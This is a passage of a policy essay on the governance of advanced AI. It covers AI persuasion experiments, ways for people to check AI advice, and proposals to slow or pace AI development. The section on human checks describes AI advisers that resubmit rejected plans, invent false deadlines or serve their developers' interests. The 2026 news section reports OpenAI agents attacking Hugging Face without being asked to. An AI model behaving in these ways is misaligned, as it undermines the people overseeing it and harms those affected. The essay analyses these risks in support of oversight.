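*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on how well AI can change people's minds, in which nearly 7,000 people took part in about 19,000 text conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with an AI or a human persuader, and then rated it again. A control group talked to an AI about something unrelated to politics.

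The human persuaders had good reason to try hard, since the best in most groups could win up to £1,000. The debaters, who included four world champions, helped choose the topics and spent an average of eight paid hours researching them. After losing to the AI, 43 of them practised against it and studied what it would have said in their place.

| Human persuaders | Change in agreement compared with the control group (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
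|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Among people who initially opposed the proposal, 48 per cent of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34 per cent of those who talked to the different groups of humans. In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

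The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can provide. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and did no better than the coached debaters.

People were also bad at spotting false claims. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and people were hardly more likely to suspect lying when more of what a persuader said was false (a correlation of 0.05). Knowing more about an issue helped only a little, as the AI's lead was 7.0 points among people who knew less and 5.4 among those who knew more. The failure to notice false claims is the most worrying result for anyone who hopes that AI advice will improve human decisions, because people could feel well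 informed and still be wrong.

The experiments don't show that an AI adviser would mislead a minister. A good adviser would be told to inform, but the AI in these experiments was told to persuade. Participants were online volunteers talking to a stranger, whereas ministers have staff who can check claims and opponents who will attack weak ones. Some of the AI models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, though others were far less accurate. Hearing so many facts from an accurate model might leave people better informed, if they could take them all in.

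When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Waiting could therefore protect voters from AI persuasion, since a vote the morning after the conversation would come long before the effect faded. But when history is compressed, much more happens during the wait. In the conservative scenario, five to ten months just after parity would contain roughly eight to 15 years' worth of ordinary progress.

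Giving everyone the same AI would not remove the problem either. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that companies could decide which positions their persuasive models argue for. If every delegation at a conference on space used the same AI adviser, the delegates could discuss its recommendation at length and still choose what its developer wanted.

### What would people have to check?

Delegates to a constitutional conference after AGI would probably insist on voting themselves, but they would be foolish to ignore good AI advice. If they all used it, unaided humans would no longer be making the decision, but that alone would not mean the delegates had lost control. Kennedy relied on analysts to tell him what the shapes in spy-plane photographs were. But he could question them, and he could compare the advice of generals who wanted to bomb with that of officials who preferred a blockade.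 People who decide with AI help would need similar ways to test what they are told.

To know whether they were still making the decisions, unaided humans would first have to find out what happens when they reject a plan. If the AI system carries on anyway, or resubmits the same plan until they approve it, their approval is a formality. A rule that a rejected plan can't be resubmitted for a month would give their refusals more effect.

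They would also need to know who set the deadline. An adviser could report a rival's launch date honestly, or it could use a false emergency to stop people from thinking. Delegates who checked the date with an independent observatory would know whether they had only an hour or could wait until next week.

Nobody could check everything an AI said, but checking a small sample would help. If seven of an adviser's 37 claims were false, someone who checked five at random would have about a two-in-three chance of finding at least one of them. Checking ten would raise the chance to 91 per cent. Sampling works for facts that people can look up, but not for a single prediction on which the whole case depends, such as whether a new constitution would survive a coup.

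A second adviser could help with predictions, as long as it didn't share the first one's faults. If two advisers each have a 10 per cent chance of missing a fatal flaw, the chance that both miss it is 1 per cent when their errors are independent, but 10 per cent when they always make the same mistakes. Models from different companies may have learned from similar data and so make similar mistakes. Delegates discussing the rights of digital minds would also have to consider conflicts of interest, because an AI adviser might gain from those rights and the company that trained it might lose. They would want advice from companies with opposing interests, and from people who had studied the question without AI.

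Delegates could test their own understanding by switching the AI off and trying to defend the decision to a sceptical colleague. They would need to explain what they were giving up, who would gain, and what evidence would change their minds, but not every technical detail. If they could only repeat the AI's summary, they would need more time or a simpler proposal.

Whether the humans' judgement affects the outcome is the hardest thing to establish. An official who has never refused anything may have seen only good proposals, or may be approving whatever appears on the screen. Airport managers face the same problem with security staff and test them by sending fake weapons through the scanners. Inspectors could occasionally slip a flawed proposal into the official's queue and see whether the official approved it, with a safeguard to stop anyone from carrying it out.

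A few large choices could pass all these checks, even in a fast-moving world. Most adults could understand a proposal to give digital minds a fixed fifth of the seats in parliament, and they could take several months to hear AI advisers argue both sides before voting. A president who had an hour to approve or reject a launch, and only one adviser to ask, would be much less able to decide for himself.

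## Could the period be lengthened or the decisions postponed?

How compressed history becomes depends partly on whether people choose to slow it down. They could slow AI itself, for instance by limiting how soon companies may use a new model to build the next one. They could let AI advance but hold back its effects on industry and in space, perhaps by capping the number of new power stations. Or they could let technology advance and postpone particular decisions, such as who owns other solar systems. Governments could also allow more time for a decision. If they agreed in advance that nobody may launch without a month's notice, a president would have a month instead of an hour to decide whether to approve a launch, and would decide better.

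Slowing AI would probably add only a few years between the early and late turning points. Limits on industry could put decades between AGI and the contest for space, but they would hardly delay disputes over digital minds. Postponing a decision could separate it from the early turning point for much longer, but only while the postponement holds.

### Delay before AGI and delay after it

A delay before AGI postpones the early and late turning points together. It gives people more time to prepare but does not lengthen the period after AGI. The table shows the effects of different delays, applying the earlier growth formula to MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative scenario with λ at 0.75.

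| Change to the scenario | When parity arrives | Time for the first century's worth of progress |
|---|---|---|
| None | As before | 5.5 years |
| AI and chip-making both stop for two years | 2 years later | 5.5 years |
| AI stops for two years, but the stock of chips doubles each year | 2 years later | 4.6 years |
| The same software arrives early, with a quarter of the chips | 2 years earlier | 6.4 years |
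| After parity, research effort takes twice as long to double | As before | 9.9 years |

A pause can even shorten the period that follows it. Bostrom (2026) warns in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that hardware and algorithms may keep improving during a pause, so that AI advances explosively once it ends. In the table's example, research effort jumps fourfold when the pause ends, and the first century's worth of progress takes about ten months less.

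Starting earlier, when there are fewer chips, would lengthen the period. Improvements in software must run out eventually, and peak research effort then depends on the number of chips available to run the best software. With a quarter of the chips, peak effort would be a quarter as high and technology would advance about a third as fast. But in the example, people gain ten months after parity and lose two years before it, which is worse for anyone who still has a treaty to negotiate.

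### Ways to slow an intelligence explosion

In the Forethought essay *How to Make the Future Better*, MacAskill sets out several ways to lengthen the period. A country well ahead of its rivals could stop and start AI development without falling behind. The United States might build such a lead by investing heavily in AI, protecting its models from theft, attracting Chinese researchers and restricting chip exports. At the crucial time, it could keep its companies from pooling their chips, since pooling would roughly triple the computing power available for the largest training runs. It could also insist that human decisions remain essential to AI research, so that the research could go no faster than people could approve it.

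A country that is a year ahead of its rivals can use that year to slow down before AGI or after it. If it uses the whole year before AGI, its rivals will have caught up by the time the later decisions have to be made. Building the lead also means racing, which brings AGI closer.

If several countries developed AGI together, they would have no reason to race. A joint project between the United States and China looks politically impossible today. But Forethought points out that Britain and France became allies in the early 1900s after centuries of war, and that Egypt and Israel became strategic partners in the late 1970s. A joint project without China could still have a longer lead than any single country would. The danger is that one project would hold enormous power. MacAskill therefore prefers a fully global project, a coalition of democracies that balance one another, or a leading country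 whose companies share the technology between them.

Ordinary regulation could also slow AI development. Governments could require safety tests for any AI that works on AI development, or give AI systems a right to payment for their labour, which would make automated research more expensive. Either rule would disadvantage the countries that adopted it unless others did the same, and compliance would be very hard to check.

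### The prisoner's dilemma

Two countries may race even if both would rather go slowly together than race each other. Suppose each gains 3 units a year if both go slowly and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gains 5 and the other gets nothing. Each country then does better by racing whatever its rival does. It gains 5 instead of 3 if the rival goes slowly, and 1 instead of nothing if the rival races.

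Repeating the contest can solve this. Suppose each country will race forever once it catches the other cheating, and let δ be the chance that the contest continues for another year. Going slowly is worth 3/(1 − δ) in total, and cheating is worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ), so cooperation is at least as good as cheating if δ is at least one half. An intelligence explosion could push δ below one half because a single successful sprint could end the contest.

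MacAskill is fairly hopeful about a slowdown, because he thinks realistic spying would make a sprint very hard to hide. He also expects leaders in both countries to want a slower pace, since an economy that doubled every six months could threaten whoever was in power. But his argument depends on how quickly spies notice a sprint. If one country held its research effort constant while the other cheated, the cheat's effort would grow by 14 per cent in a month and fivefold in a year at the conservative rate, or by 31 per cent and 25-fold at the aggressive rate. Monthly inspections might catch the cheat in time, but yearly ones would probably be too late.

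### Slower factories

Power stations and chip factories take longer to build than software and are easier to see, so governments have more ways to restrain an industrial explosion than a software one. They could agree on how many to build each year. Forethought suggests that the United States could start by limiting its own new power generation and wait for China to do the same. Rules that require people to supervise robots would also delay a fully automated economy, and workers would have a reason to support those rules.

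If the major powers capped growth in energy use at 10 per cent a year, the hundredfold rise needed to send a few probes to nearby stars fairly easily would take 48 years instead of three to 17. The ten-million-fold rise needed for a mass launch to other galaxies would take about 170 years instead of 12 to 58. Decisions about space would again be a separate, later turning point, even with superintelligence already in use on Earth. An agreement to leave the solar system's unclaimed resources alone for now would also lower the ceiling on industrial growth, by a factor of about a billion according to Forethought.

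Digital minds would be much less affected. Even if regulators froze the number of chips, the digital workforce could grow tenfold a year as each worker came to need less compute. Courts would therefore gain little time to decide who pays an AI agent's debts.

### Putting off particular decisions

Some decisions can wait while technology advances. Governments could adopt an interim constitution, withhold votes from digital minds for a fixed period, or ban claims to other stars. But they can't postpone deciding whom a powerful AI obeys once it is running.

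A moratorium on settlement beyond the solar system is the most promising example, because few governments will be able to launch probes at first and no interstellar mission is urgent. Forethought suggests an exception for missions that inspectors have verified as scientific. That exception would be hard to police if Armstrong and Sandberg are right that a 30-gram payload could copy itself at its destination. The moratorium would also have to stop every unauthorised launch, because nobody could catch a probe that had left at 99 per cent of light speed. If the chance of a breach were 1 per cent a year, the moratorium would have a 61 per cent chance of lasting 50 years.

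For laws and institutions, MacAskill recommends sunset clauses, under which a law expires unless legislators renew it. He cites Thomas Jefferson, who argued in a letter to James Madison that every law naturally expires after 19 years, because the earth belongs to the living generation. MacAskill thinks temporary rules suit questions that nobody is yet wise enough to settle, such as AI rights and the use of space resources.

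Intelsat, the satellite project, shows that interim agreements can work. They helped persuade countries other than the United States to join, since those countries could bargain again later. But the agreements lasted nine years, which would bring 90 years' worth of technical change if technology moved ten times faster. Intelsat's members also had little reason to fear that one of them would use the interim period to become unbeatable, whereas the temporary managers of an AGI project might do that.

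The life of a law could instead depend on subjective time, so that it expires after a certain amount of computation. Suppose a law lapses once the world has done as much research as it would do in 20 years at the rate when the law was passed. If research effort grows fivefold a year, the law will lapse after about two years and two months. If legislators renew it for the same amount of research, it will lapse again after five months, and then after three. This would keep laws from staying in force after the conditions they were written for have changed, but human legislators would soon do little except renew laws. They would need to allow more research at each renewal or set a minimum period in calendar time.

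What happens when a law expires also matters. When a temporary licence to mine asteroids expires, the miners have to stop and negotiate, but the end of a temporary ban may lead everyone to rush to start mining at once. A ban is safer if it stays in force until governments agree on a replacement, although any government that likes the ban can then block the replacement forever.

### The long reflection

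Ord and MacAskill have favoured a much broader postponement, known as the long reflection. In *The Precipice*, Ord proposes that humanity first make itself safe from extinction and other permanent disasters, then take a long time to work out what sort of future would be best before committing to one. AI could do much of the thinking quickly. But if the reflection is meant to change what people want, it has to include human conversation and perhaps new generations, which would still take as long as they do now.

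Hanson objects that only a worldwide authority could stop every group from acting independently during the delay. Its officials could suppress conclusions they disliked or keep declaring that the world was not yet ready to decide.

To halt every irreversible change, a government would have to watch nearly everyone, which is a serious objection to doing so. The objection is weaker against a narrower postponement, such as a ban on interstellar launches, because its enforcers would need less power. Inspectors would mainly have to watch a few very large launchers and their power supplies, and people could go on arguing, inventing things and changing their governments.

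### What delay would cost

About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom argues that superintelligence could prevent most of these deaths by curing disease and ageing. He compares developing it to risky surgery for a fatal condition. In his simplest model, people live another 40 years on average without superintelligence, and about 1,400 if it keeps their risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old. Launching it at once would then raise life expectancy as long as the chance that it killed everyone was below 97 per cent.

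Developers could delay launching AGI instead of choosing between launching now and never launching. When safety research can reduce the risk over time, Bostrom finds that some delay is often best, usually a few years at most. The longest delays make sense when safety improves fairly slowly. If it improves very fast, a short wait is enough, and if it barely improves, waiting achieves little.

On a rough calculation, a year's delay would cause at most 62 million extra deaths, or about 0.8 per cent of the world's population. If only people alive today count, and every life counts equally, the delay is worthwhile when it lowers the chance of human extinction by more than about 0.8 percentage points. The true threshold is probably lower, because even a superintelligence would need time to develop treatments and get them to everyone.

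Bostrom's models are less favourable to short delays than they would be with actual death rates. They assume a constant risk of death before AGI. With 40 years of life left on average, that risk is 2.5 per cent a year, more than three times the actual rate. Real deaths are concentrated among the old, so fewer people would die in the first few years of waiting than his models imply.

Bostrom also considers only the interests of people who already exist. A longtermist would count future generations too, and Bostrom notes that this can justify even very long delays if they reduce existential risk. Interests differ among existing people as well, since someone who is 85 or gravely ill has more reason to want a quick launch than a healthy 20-year-old.

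These drawbacks are a strong reason not to slow AI, but hardly a reason not to postpone the late decisions. Medical research can continue while the ownership of other solar systems remains unsettled or a temporary constitution is in force.

Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after AGI becomes possible, when researchers can study the actual system and use its help. In his models, the best policy under many assumptions is therefore to move quickly to AGI and then pause for months or a few years before using it widely. Such a pause would also give governments time to consult AI about a constitution before AI transformed the economy. But a rival would have most to gain from going ahead at that point, and Bostrom thinks the world could become more dangerous around then, for instance because AI had made bioweapons easier to produce.

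He lists many ways a pause could backfire. Developers might move to secret programmes or less careful countries. An exemption for national security could shift the work to armies, with less public oversight. The agency that enforces the pause could push society towards totalitarianism. A short moratorium could become permanent. A pause that came too early might also discredit the idea before a pause would be most useful.

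### Pacing in late 2026

An open letter titled *Pacing the Frontier* appeared in July 2026. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, took up the phrase that September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026). He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. He was also alarmed that a swarm of OpenAI agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face without being asked to. He thought that "an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, if researchers used the time to improve alignment. He thought a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them.

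Amodei proposed putting independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress among companies in democracies, and seeking agreement with China. But he did not want a slowdown to let China overtake the United States and its allies. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he supported tighter limits on exports of chips and chip-making equipment. Those limits would protect the lead that allows the United States and its allies to slow down without being overtaken, but they also give China a reason to see the plan as an attempt to hold it back.

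The American and Chinese governments reacted much as one would expect in a prisoner's dilemma. Alberto Romero recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind backed Amodei's proposal, while President Trump refused to slow down and said that "whoever wins AI wins". China's Global Times called the proposal an attempt to curb Chinese AI and preserve American dominance.

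At a summit in late September, the two governments did agree to something narrower, a channel for discussing AI incidents, as reported in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Experts quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected it to handle notifications, not technological cooperation or comprehensive rules for AI. Even that would require each country to make its own companies report incidents, and both countries to agree on which ones were serious enough to share. A former American security official thought the summit's limited results might be close to the most the relationship would allow.

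In November, Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen and agreed that people should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI, according to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that he said this wouldn't affect the two countries' competition, and Washington had just tightened its restrictions on chips. No written statement from the talks included the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Trump meanwhile said he opposed "anything to control or stifle" superintelligence, but added that it needed watching.

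On 30 November, Amodei (2026) made his proposal more specific in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He still called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", but he wanted legislation to include a speed limit. For the first 60 to 90 days after developing a significantly better model, a company would not be allowed to use it to improve future models, and a government agency could extend the wait substantially. Anthropic would begin with a 14-day wait as an experiment. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, the company had also put off the main training of its next model from November to January and had used the time to fix more than 18,000 security issues.

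In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimated what these measures would achieve. His figures are medians from a model with very uncertain results, and the first two rows assume the wait applies throughout the period of rapid progress.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| Wait of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
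| Wait of 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| One six-week delay in training | 2 to 3 days | 2 to 3 days |

A waiting period delays the second milestone more than the first because it applies again to each new model. The longer wait would add very roughly one and a half to three months between the two milestones. The single delay in training would add almost nothing, because in Lifland's model it delays dangerous capabilities in general by the same two or three days. If pacing is meant to leave more time for decisions after AGI, a rule that keeps applying is much more useful than a pause that ends before AGI.

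Several critics thought the plan too weak. Häggström had earlier compared Amodei's proposal to driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog and slowing from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour. After seeing the 14-day offer, he changed the second figure to 85 in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). He imagined that AI might need six more generations to become extremely capable once self-improvement took off. Six 14-day waits would total 12 weeks, but the real delay would be shorter because researchers could keep working with the previous model.

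Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible while it seeks a deal with China. If China is determined to race, he would have the United States resume research, but only as fast as necessary to stay ahead. He thinks a slowdown by American companies alone would not be enough, because making the risk very small will take many years, far longer than the American lead allows.

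Any such deal would work only if outsiders could see what companies are doing. Zvi Mowshowitz observes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that AI companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly because they have trade secrets to protect. Governments would also have military secrets to protect, and they would have to let in inspectors from a rival country.
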